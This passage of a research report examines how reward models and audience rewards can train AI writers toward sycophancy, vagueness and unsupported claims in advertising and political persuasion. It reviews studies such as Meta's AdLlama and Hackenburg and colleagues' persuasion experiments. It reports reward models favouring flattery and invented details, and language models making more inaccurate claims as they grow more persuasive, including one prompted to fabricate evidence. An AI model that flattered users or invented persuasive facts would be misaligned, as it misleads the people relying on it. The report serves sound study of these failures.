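A reward model can fail to capture some of its raters' judgement or exaggerate their weaknesses, so researchers also test the reward models themselves. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models by generating, for each prompt, 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

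Correction scored higher on the remaining prompts, which were the majority. To test how selecting answers by score affects sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a writer more honest on one subject and less honest on another, and an average over all subjects would hide this difference.

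Fein and colleagues tested agreement more strictly, using only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. A user's suggestion of a wrong answer was then enough to make the five reward models favour it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate came from an older model, but a newer one reached 58%.

Several traits besides flattery can win a comparison without making a text more useful. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model exaggerate that trait while changing as little else as possible. They collected three human judgements on each pair and compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

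The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate vagueness with a reply that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", in place of a specific statement about fat, inflammation and diabetes. This is close to puffery. They suggest that vague statements may go unpenalised in training data because they are hard to prove false.

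The results for sycophancy depended on the type of judge. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models did so at a similar rate, but general-purpose language models chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model to save money may therefore reward flattery more, at least with models of that generation.

The human choices in the reward models' training data were only slightly skewed. For example, when only one of two answers used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average across the five traits, but with people's choices at −0.12. So a weak pattern in the data can become a strong preference in the reward model, even when people dislike the trait in isolation.

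Developers have tried to remove the best-known of these biases, the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models now have the opposite problem, and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is most likely to shift the pressure onto sycophancy and expressed confidence. The same paper lists "hallucinated supporting details", which would include an invented 20-year lamp life, among what reward models have been found to favour.

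Giving the judge written principles may help, but not with every judge. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models fitted to the choices of language models that judged answers by the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma still rewarded sycophancy. The one fitted to Qwen's choices gave it almost no weight, and the one fitted to GPT-OSS's penalised it.

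Most of these audits used questions with right and wrong answers, but advertisements are closer to creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test of whether reward models can predict which of two pieces of writing people prefer. Standard reward models, which output only a score, were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first were right 81.8% of the time. Results varied by genre, with individual models scoring from 18.2% to 92%.

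One of the genres is promotional communication, but the benchmark can't show whether judges would trade accuracy for appeal. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the benchmark's pairs, both texts in each pair passed a check for factual accuracy before eleven professional evaluators scored them for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A reward model that did well on this test would be good at spotting the more moving of two accurate advertisements, but it might still prefer a false one that was more moving.

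### Which argument is more convincing?

Another line of research asks people about persuasion itself. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, analysed four public datasets of arguments in English, whose labels record quite different things:

| Dataset | Items analysed | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | 11,650 | Which of two arguments crowdworkers found more convincing |
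| IBM Argument Quality | 14,003 | Which of two arguments had the higher quality rating |
| ChangeMyView | 8,526 | Whether a reply changed the view of the person it answered, by that person's own account |
| Anthropic Persuasion | 3,882 | Whether a reader's attitude moved by more than one point after reading |

As Gong and colleagues describe them, none of these labels records whether the argument's claims were true. The first two are judgements about a text, and the other two are closer to an audience reward because they depend on someone changing their mind.

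A text that people call convincing may not change their minds. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both kinds of judgement, with a minimal prompt and no examples. It predicted which of two arguments people had found more convincing for 86% of the pairs in UKPConvArg1. In ChangeMyView, it predicted whether a reply had changed someone's mind for only 53% of the replies, where guessing would get about half right. Part of the reason is probably that a change of mind depends on the reader as well as the text. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Still, a simulated audience that is good at predicting which argument people will call convincing may still be unable to predict whom the argument will persuade.

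Gong and colleagues also looked for the features that winning arguments share. One of their measures, called "evidence", counts statistics, named sources and named people or organisations. It was one of the stronger predictors of winning in UKPConvArg1 and had a clearly positive effect in ChangeMyView, though the effect was weaker in the other two datasets. The measure counts made-up statistics the same as real ones. Arguments that cite evidence tend to do well, which could help honest writers, but it would help dishonest writers just as much if readers can't tell real evidence from invented evidence. These datasets can't show whether readers can.

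Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, asked crowdworkers about agreement and persuasion separately. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. For each of 100 posts, three crowdworkers saw a human reply that had changed the poster's view and a counter-argument by GPT-3.5. The crowdworkers said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's view.

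The raters chose GPT-3.5's reply in 83% of cases. In 58 cases they either agreed with both replies or disagreed with both, and still tended to prefer the generated one. In the other 42 they agreed with only one reply, and in 37 of those they also chose it as the more persuasive. They may have assumed that whatever appealed to them would appeal to the poster, or they may have come to agree with a reply because its argument was strong.

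The human replies in this experiment had already changed the poster's view, while the generated ones were never tested on the poster. GPT-3.5's replies might have worked even better, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them. But there is some reason to doubt it, because human replies on the forum were more likely to change the poster's view when they conveyed knowledge, and the generated replies did so less often than the successful human ones. Nearly all the generated replies instead expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Raters preferred the generated replies about as strongly when the human reply conveyed knowledge as when it also relied on trust.

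Dönmez and Falenska do not describe checking the facts in either kind of reply. A reward model trained on such choices would learn what crowdworkers think will persuade somebody else, which is only a guess about persuasiveness, and a persuasive text may not be honest.

### The missing honesty labels

None of the comparison sets described here consists of marketing or advocacy texts that are each labelled for honesty. Hosking and colleagues came closest by collecting both quality scores and error marks for product descriptions. But their published results combine those descriptions with news summaries and how-to guides, and their own careful checks cover only 300 texts in all.

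A suitable dataset could be fairly simple. For each pair of advertisements, it would need the product sheet, the judge's choice, what the judge could see, and a list of the claims in each text that the sheet doesn't support. Researchers could then take the pairs in which only one text makes an unsupported claim and count how often the judge chose that text. To catch paltering (misleading readers with true statements), they would also have to ask readers what they believed after reading.

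## What advertising research says people like, learn from and buy

Advertisers compared texts long before AI developers did, and they could often record what people bought instead of asking for ratings. Their results suggest what a model would learn from an audience reward and give some idea of how often buyers punish a false claim.

### Why advertising works

Economists disagree about why people respond to advertisements. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a survey whose final version came out in 2007, describes three views:

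- Under the persuasive view, advertising changes people's tastes and makes similar products seem different, which lets companies charge more.
- Under the informative view, advertising tells people cheaply what is for sale, where and at what price, which makes companies compete harder.
- Under the complementary view, advertising adds to the enjoyment of the product. The owner of an expensive watch may get more pleasure from it because everyone has seen the advertisements.

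Bagwell's review of advertising research concludes that no single view of advertising holds in all settings. If the informative view did, an audience reward would be much less worrying, because the winning text would usually be the one that told readers most. In the research Bagwell reviews, Comanor and Wilson found that among 41 consumer-goods industries, those that advertised more relative to their sales also made higher profits. This fits the persuasive view, although profitable companies also have more reason to advertise. Telser found only a very weak link between advertising and market concentration across 42 industries. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares shifted more where companies advertised more, as the informative view would predict if advertising helps newcomers.

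Marketing researchers have measured the information in advertisements more directly. Resnik and Stern (1977) listed 14 kinds of useful information, such as price, performance, contents and guarantees. Only about half of the American television commercials they examined contained any. Abernethy and Franke (1996) pooled dozens of later studies that used the same list and found an average of about two kinds per advertisement.

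The invented lamp draft is the most informative of the three by this method, because it gives both a power and a lifetime. Like the "evidence" measure of Gong and colleagues, the count does not depend on whether the information is true.

Readers don't always want more information, either. In a sample of ads from nine American magazines, more information went with higher readership for products that people can judge before buying, but lower readership for convenience products that they have to try. A model rewarded for holding readers' attention might learn to give more information about products like suits and less about products like soap.

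### How soon buyers find out

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that buyers keep many advertisements honest by not coming back to a seller who disappointed them. This works only if they can tell that a claim was false. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, sets out a standard division based on when buyers can check. The lamp claims here are invented:

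| Kind of claim | Lamp example | When the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "White, with a round base" | Before buying |
| Experience | "Bright enough to read by" | After using it |
| Credence | "Protects your eyesight" | Perhaps never |

A seller gains nothing by lying about a lamp's colour, which the buyer can see. A lie about its brightness can win one sale to each customer, because the buyer finds out only after using the lamp. Lies of this kind bring in little money for cheap things that people buy often, such as soap. Rubin therefore thinks regulators should concentrate on expensive experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use, and above all on credence claims, which buyers cannot check even after use. For example, a customer cannot tell whether a repairer was right that a television needed a repair, since the set will work afterwards either way.

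The 20-year lifetime is formally an experience claim, but it takes so long to check that in practice it is close to a credence claim.

Nelson also argued that even an advertisement without information can be a sign of a good product. Customers are more likely to return to a good product, so its maker gains more from attracting them and should advertise more. Bagwell reports Schmalensee's objection that if bad products are cheaper to make, their sellers may earn more on each sale and so gain more from advertising.

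Experiments with artificial markets give some reason to doubt that the need for repeat purchases is enough to make sellers supply good quality. A report published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, describes markets in which sellers could not develop reputations for poor quality. These markets ended up with only poor products, despite the sellers' need for repeat purchases. A rule requiring truthful advertising or labelling did give sellers enough incentive to supply good quality.

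A model trained on clicks would have even less incentive to be truthful than Nelson's sellers. If an advertisement describes a black lamp as white, the shopper sees the mistake on the product page and leaves, but the click has already counted as a success. A reward based on purchases would catch that lie, and one based on repeat purchases or returns would also catch some false experience claims. None of these signals would catch a false credence claim if buyers never learned it was false.

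### Does a likeable advertisement sell?

Developers who collect ratings hope that people's opinions of a text predict something useful. In advertising, the best-known test of this is the Advertising Research Foundation's copy-testing project, which Haley and Baldinger described in 1991. The project used five pairs of television commercials. Both commercials in a pair were for the same brand, and earlier market tests had shown that one sold more. The researchers interviewed viewers to see which of the usual survey measures predicted which commercial sold more. Liking the commercial was one of the best predictors.

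With only five pairs, a measure with no predictive value would identify all five winners one time in 32, so a project that tries dozens of measures can expect about one to do so by luck. Even if liking does predict sales, neither liking nor sales shows whether the commercial was accurate.

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010) offers much stronger evidence about what sells. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues worked with a South African company that made small, expensive loans. The company sent offers to 53,194 former customers, randomly varying the monthly interest rate, from 3.25% to 11.75%, and eight features of the letter. Overall, 8.5% of the customers applied.

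The table shows how much some of these changes raised or lowered the share of customers who applied:

| Change to the offer | Effect on applications, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate one point lower per month | +0.29 | Yes |
| One example loan instead of four | +0.68 | Yes |
| No particular use suggested for the loan | +0.59 | Yes |
| Photo of a woman instead of a man | +0.57 | Yes |
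| Interest rate shown in the examples | +0.25 | No |
| Rate described as "low" or "special" | +0.01 | No |
| Comparison with a competitor's higher rate | −0.02 | No |

The woman's photo gave no information about the loan, yet it brought in about as many applicants as cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average rate offered. Showing one example instead of four also attracted more customers, although it gave them less information. The comparison with a competitor gave customers a reason they could check, but it had no detectable effect.

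These results fit the persuasive view, but there are several reasons for caution. The customers had all borrowed from this company before, so they already knew most of what a letter could tell them. A joint test of all the content features gave a p-value of 0.07 for applying and 0.04 for obtaining a loan, which is only moderate evidence that content mattered at all. The experiment could detect a single feature's effect only if it was at least as large as the effect of a two- or three-point rate cut. Effects large enough to be detected tend to be partly due to chance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the estimates.

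Bertrand and colleagues had only modest success predicting which features would matter. A model trained on the same data would learn that the photo worked, even without a theory of why.

Bertrand and colleagues also varied the deadline for accepting the lender's offer and found no sign that short deadlines prompted people to act. Demand was much higher with a six-week deadline than with a two-week one. They also found no link between a letter's content and later default, though with only 3,944 loans they could have missed a small one. At least in this market, the reward for persuasion would have favoured attractive photos and simple letters over short deadlines and falsehoods, though the letters contained no falsehoods.

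### When the false claims stop

Researchers can test whether false claims sell by tracking demand after a company has to drop them. *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (Rao and Wang, 2015), a working paper published in revised form in 2017, uses records of household purchases and company advertising to study four popular products whose makers had settled FTC charges. Demand fell after the claims ended, which suggests that the claims had been winning customers. News of a settlement could also have put some buyers off, so the loss of the claims may not explain the whole fall.

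According to a summary in Outlook Business' *Not that healthy*, the false claims had the most effect on new buyers, who kept buying after the claims were withdrawn. If so, a false claim can keep earning a company money after it ends. That would be evidence against the theory that companies lose repeat customers by deceiving them, at least about health benefits that buyers can't easily verify.

Some deceptive advertisements do not leave buyers worse off. Rubin discusses advertisements such as "Regularly $100, now $75" for a product that normally sells for $75. In an experiment by Urbany and colleagues, exaggerated "regular" prices influenced even sceptical shoppers but did not leave them with measurably less money than others. Rubin argues that strict rules against such advertisements could do harm by discouraging discount shops from advertising their prices. The shoppers in the experiment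 suffered what El-Sayed and colleagues would call a process harm without an outcome harm, but a model trained on their choices would still have learned to invent a regular price.

Deception can also harm other sellers. *The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) found that people deceived by one advertisement responded less well to later ones, both from the same company and from others. The paper attributes this to defensive stereotyping, in which deception gives people a worse opinion of advertising in general, so they believe less of what they read. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) found that distrust could carry over even to unrelated products and companies.

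Advertisers as a group therefore have a reason to want honesty, but an individual advertiser bears only part of the harm its lies cause. Preference comparisons leave out even more of that harm. Suppose invented lamp lifetimes make shoppers trust all lamp advertisements less, and every draft loses a tenth of its clicks. The same draft still wins each comparison, so the reward model's training data does not reflect the loss.

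### Clicks and stated wishes

Clicks are easy to collect, but people often click on things they wouldn't ask for. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking system chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The system ranked posts largely by how likely people were to like, share or reply to them. It showed users more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political posts the system had chosen.

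That study covered a social media feed, where anger may attract more attention than it would in an advertisement, but the general difficulty also applies to marketing. A study of Facebook marketing by Lee and colleagues found that informative posts drew less engagement than posts that gave the brand a personality, for instance by mentioning its charitable work. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites this result in its review of personalised advertising. A shopper comparing two lamps would presumably want to know the wattage, but a reward based on audience engagement could teach a model to write about the shop's charitable work instead.

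An approval reward avoids some of this because it asks people what they want. But they still have to notice when a claim is unsupported, and stated wishes also have biases. Bertrand and colleagues point to research in which people say they want a large set of options and then become less likely to choose any of them.

### What US law asks of an advertisement

American law treats the puffed lamp draft and the invented one differently. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

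The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, on the theory that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. Courts take a similar line when companies sue each other, though whether a phrase is puffery can depend on the sentences around it. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's, a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, by itself, an opinion that nobody could sue over. The court thought the slogan became misleading when Papa John's ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the comparisons affected what people bought.

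Rubin explains that until 1970 the FTC had to prove a claim deceptive, and that afterwards the advertiser had to have adequate "substantiation" for it. Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before the advertisement runs, and health claims usually need scientific evidence. The "20 years" in the invented draft would break this rule on the day of publication, even if the lamp lasted 30. This legal test is very close to the definition of an unsupported claim, and a developer could apply it to training data by asking what evidence the writer had.

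Economists disagree about what the change achieved. Rubin cites Sauer and Leffler, who found that it made advertising more informative, and Higgins and McChesney, who found that it mainly raised the profits of large advertising agencies.

The law has gaps, too. Different rules cover a food's label and its advertisements, according to the FTC's policy statement on food advertising. Regulators can also pursue only a small share of advertisements. Rubin warns that partial enforcement may even backfire if people believe that someone checks every claim and become less skeptical.

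### Choosing between human and AI advertisements

Meguellati and colleagues tested whether people prefer advertisements made by AI. In their main experiment, 800 Americans each chose between a human-made and an AI-made advertisement for an invented phone called the Xphone. The AI versions combined text from a language model with an image generated by Midjourney. People preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time.

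Each participant saw advertisements based on one of four kinds of appeal, with 200 people in each group:

| Appeal | What it emphasises | Share choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Expert endorsement and credibility | 63.0% |
| Consensus | Popularity with other users | 62.5% |
| Cognition | Logical reasons and product features | 59.5% |
| Scarcity | Limited supply or time | 51.5% |

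Meguellati and colleagues did not measure whether either version was accurate, and they hardly could have, because the phone was fictional. No expert has endorsed the Xphone and nobody uses it, so any advertisement that cites experts or users has invented them. The human-written advertisements used the same four appeals, so the experiment compared two versions of each appeal. It did not include a plain, accurate advertisement for comparison.

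The figure of 59.1% also comes from 800 choices between just four pairs of advertisements. For each appeal, one of the researchers, who had no training in advertising, picked the final AI version from the output of three language models. The images differed as well as the words, so the text may not explain the result. About a third of the comments praised the colours of the AI advertisements or the match between image and text. In an earlier experiment with 400 people, where the image stayed the same and GPT-3.5 wrote only a one-line message, 51.1% chose the AI's line.

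Afterwards, participants guessed which advertisement came from AI. Those who guessed correctly had chosen the AI version 50.3% of the time, while those who guessed wrongly had chosen it 71.5% of the time. Meguellati and colleagues interpret the difference as a penalty for being recognised as AI. But participants chose before anyone mentioned AI, so liking an advertisement may instead have led them to assume that a person made it.

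For scarcity, neither version had a clear advantage, and participants' comments showed a general suspicion of urgency. Bertrand and colleagues had also found that short deadlines failed to attract borrowers. Together with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative cues did not consistently predict success, these results suggest that training on audience rewards won't always make a model pushier. People recognise a countdown as a sales tactic, but nothing similar warns them when an advertisement gives a false number in a neutral tone.

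### AdLlama

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta trained to write real advertisements, and reports a large test of it. AdLlama's reward came from the clicks of actual Facebook users, whereas some researchers have trained models on simulated shoppers.

AdLlama is part of a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can choose, edit or ignore. Earlier versions of the tool used a model trained to imitate a set of selected rewrites. Meta made AdLlama by taking such a model, built on the small language model Llama 2 Chat, and training it further in two steps.

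Jiang and colleagues first built a reward model from past advertisements. Some advertisers had written several texts for the same advertisement, keeping the image and target audience unchanged. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the winner. This gave them about 7 million preference comparisons. They fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as a developer would with ordinary human ratings.

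The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. This figure is low partly because chance has a large effect on which text is labeled the winner. Each text had at least 2,000 views. If two texts have 2,000 views each and true click rates of 3.3% and 3.0%, the worse one will still get more clicks nearly three times in ten.

In the second step, Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to write texts with higher scores. They added one penalty for moving too far from the starting model and another for length, because the model otherwise wrote texts that were too long. When they trained for too many steps, the score kept rising but the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, so they chose an earlier version of the model using a second reward model and a small number of human preference labels.

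Meta then randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama (17,217) or the imitation model (17,632) for ten weeks in early 2024. The advertisers produced about 640,000 variations. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the benefit was probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its proposals better.

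Jiang and colleagues report no measure of accuracy, such as how often either model added a claim that the advertiser had not made. They also do not report whether clicks led to purchases, returns or complaints. They acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. When they discuss limitations, they mention creativity, following the advertiser's instructions and variety across the platform, but not truth. The test shows that training on an audience reward can make real advertisements more effective, but not whether it makes them less honest.

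The 6.7% could come from harmless changes. Clearer sentences, more prominent selling points and prices moved to the beginning would all attract clicks. The reward model also learned from advertisements written by people, most of whom presumably knew their products and could get into trouble for lying about them.

That last point could cause problems once a model writes the advertisements. Suppose human advertisers mostly mention a long product lifetime when they have evidence for it, and such advertisements get more clicks. The reward model would learn to score lifetime claims highly. The language model, which starts from the advertiser's text and may have no product sheet, could then get the same high score by claiming a long lifetime for a product that doesn't have one. This could happen even if every advertisement in the training data were truthful.

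Meta could look for this in the variations it already has. Each one began as an advertiser's own text, so a checker could count the factual claims that the variation adds and compare the rates for AdLlama and the imitation model. Some added claims would be true, since the original might leave out things the advertiser knows.

For now, the main safeguard in the tool is the advertiser, who has to select a variation before Facebook will show it. A shop owner who reads the suggestions carefully will notice a claim that the original ad didn't make, such as that a lamp lasts 20 years. But the owner may leave it in, because they want an ad that gets more clicks.

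## Experiments on whether AI persuades people with accurate claims

Meta's test of AdLlama recorded clicks but not accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 19 language models argue with British adults about politics, used data on past conversations to make some of the models more persuasive, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

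### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 42,357 people between December 2024 and May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants includes some people more than once.

Each participant saw one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a language model and answered the same three questions again. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average support at the end.

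The models had instructions to argue for the position without revealing that they were trying to persuade anyone. Each conversation also used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Under the "information" strategy, for example, the model had to lead with facts and evidence, while under "storytelling" it had to use personal stories. With the most basic prompt, the model just had to be as persuasive as it could.

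GPT-4o extracted the factual claims from each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% of all claims passed. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated strongly with the automatic ones, at 0.84. However, all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than most of the other models.

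A claim can be accurate in this sense without being supported, since a model can guess and be right. The checker also rated claims one at a time, so it would have missed paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

### Selecting replies by predicted belief change

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from an audience reward, using changes in people's opinions instead of clicks. They did this in several steps:

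1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first study, with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into shorter ones that stopped after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
3. They trained GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the participant would have moved by the end. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, to keep it from fitting the data too closely.
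4. In new conversations, the arguing model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

This is best-of-N selection, repeated at every turn.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared this with training models to imitate successful conversations. They chose conversations in which people's opinions had shifted more than expected given their starting opinion, the issue and their background, and trained Meta's open Llama models on 9,270 of them.

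The table shows how each method changed persuasion, the number of claims per conversation and the share of claims rated accurate. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Method | Models | Persuasion, points | Claims | Accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model | Llama, second study | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Imitation | Llama, second study | +0.26* | +0.42 | +4.89 |
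| Selection by reward model | Commercial, second study | −0.08* | +0.11* | −1.20* |
| Selection by reward model | Commercial, third study | +0.80 | +0.32* | −0.30* |

Selection made the Llama models, which started with an effect of 7.3 points, considerably more persuasive. The smaller model, which can run on a laptop, went from 5.9 points to 9.0 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Accuracy fell slightly, with about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. But choosing the best of 12 replies applies only mild optimisation pressure, and a long run of reinforcement learning with the same reward model might reduce accuracy more.

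Imitation made the Llama models more accurate but not reliably more persuasive, probably because of where the examples came from. Hackenburg and colleagues left out conversations by the weaker models, and most of the rest came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama models may have learned that model's general behavior, including its relatively high accuracy, without learning whatever had changed people's minds.

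The commercial models in the third study became slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy", which fits the Llama results better than the commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection increased persuasion less in commercial models because their candidate replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. That could also explain why accuracy hardly changed.

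### More claims, and more of them wrong

A much larger change came from OpenAI's own training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were probably the same size. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. For comparison, the studies' trend line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

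OpenAI has not published enough about the training of either version to show what caused the difference. The March version came out about a month before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, so training for user approval is one possible cause, but many other changes could also explain the difference.

The newer version also made far more claims. In the third study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the information prompt with the seven other prompts for four models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the other prompts and the second is for the information prompt:

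| Model | Persuasive effect, points | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate, although it contained no instruction to make false claims. Its instructions were to cite specific studies and concentrate on facts the person probably didn't know. A model that follows them for 20 or 30 claims may run out of facts it can recall accurately and start getting details wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for both a fall in the share of accurate claims and a rise in the number of inaccurate ones.

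Participants did not seem to notice the errors. They rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100, and the information prompt raised the average from 71 to 80 for the March version of GPT-4o and from 66 to 75 for Grok-3, even though more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate under that prompt. An approval reward based on how much users felt they had learned would also have favoured the less accurate conversations.

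Across all the studies, the information prompt was 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic prompt. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no detectable difference, and appeals to the participant's moral values did slightly worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only 0.43 points. In these studies, an audience reward would therefore have favoured long lists of apparent facts.

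Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. But the prompts may also have changed the quality of the arguments or made the tone more authoritative, which could account for some of this association.

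Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personal details. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations that it predicted would be most persuasive, then looked at what had happened in them:

- Support moved by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points in all conversations.
- Among people who had disagreed with the position at first, it moved by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.
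- The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6.
- The checker rated 30.0% of the claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

These figures imply almost seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

The more persuasive models may have been less accurate because false claims are more convincing than true ones, since a writer who invents facts can invent exactly the fact the argument needs. In that case, an honest model would be at a disadvantage. Another possible explanation is that the number of claims persuades people and the errors are a side effect. A developer might then be able to remove the errors and keep most of the persuasive effect.

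Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the larger Llama model to act as "an unscrupulous canvasser" and invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower (95% confidence interval −1.74 to +0.28), so telling the model to invent evidence gave it little or no persuasive advantage.

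This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the model became only slightly less accurate. Information prompts in that study produced about nine claims per conversation, so a fall of 2.51 percentage points means roughly one extra inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. The result shows that this instruction didn't help this model, but not what would have happened if the model had lied much more often.

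The other test used all the experimental conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the average change in opinion in each condition:

change in opinion = constant + a × (all claims) + b × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim adds a points, and an inaccurate one adds a + b. If b is positive, false claims persuade better than true ones. If b is zero, they work equally well. In the first study, participants had two conversations, and the formula gives separate results for each:

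| Study | Accurate claim (a) | Difference if inaccurate (b) | 95% interval for b | Inaccurate claim (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first conversation | +1.21 | −3.45 | −4.05 to −2.86 | −2.24 |
| First study, second conversation | +0.43 | −0.20 | −4.07 to +3.66 | +0.23 |
| Second study | +0.49 | −0.35 | −0.89 to +0.18 | +0.14 |
| Third study | +0.31 | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.08 | +0.01 |

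None of the four estimates of b is positive, and two are clearly negative. In the third study, an accurate claim added about a third of a point, while an inaccurate claim added almost nothing.

The first row probably overstates how much inaccuracy reduces persuasion. That part of the experiment included some very small models that both argued badly and got facts wrong, so their poor arguments may explain much of the difference. The interval in the second row is too wide to be useful. More generally, Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomize which claims were true, so accurate and inaccurate conversations may have differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would fix the number of claims and vary only whether they were true.

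Still, the comparison between GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 fits the same pattern. Under the information prompt, each model made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, estimated by multiplying its average number of claims by its accuracy. Grok-3 also made about 19 inaccurate claims, compared with about six for GPT-4.5, yet it was 3.7 points less persuasive.

So the evidence favours the explanation that falsehood accompanies a high density of claims. But preference training could make a model less honest even if falsehood isn't the reason for the high scores. If raters prefer long lists of facts, and those lists contain more errors, training on their preferences will produce more errors. A model rewarded for lamp advertisements full of figures might use every figure on the product sheet and then invent more, even if shoppers cared only about how many there were.

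The results also don't show that false claims are unpersuasive. A model seems to gain nothing by choosing a false claim over a true one, but once it has run out of true claims, it can still gain by inventing a false one if a + b is above zero. The second and third studies don't establish whether a + b is above zero.

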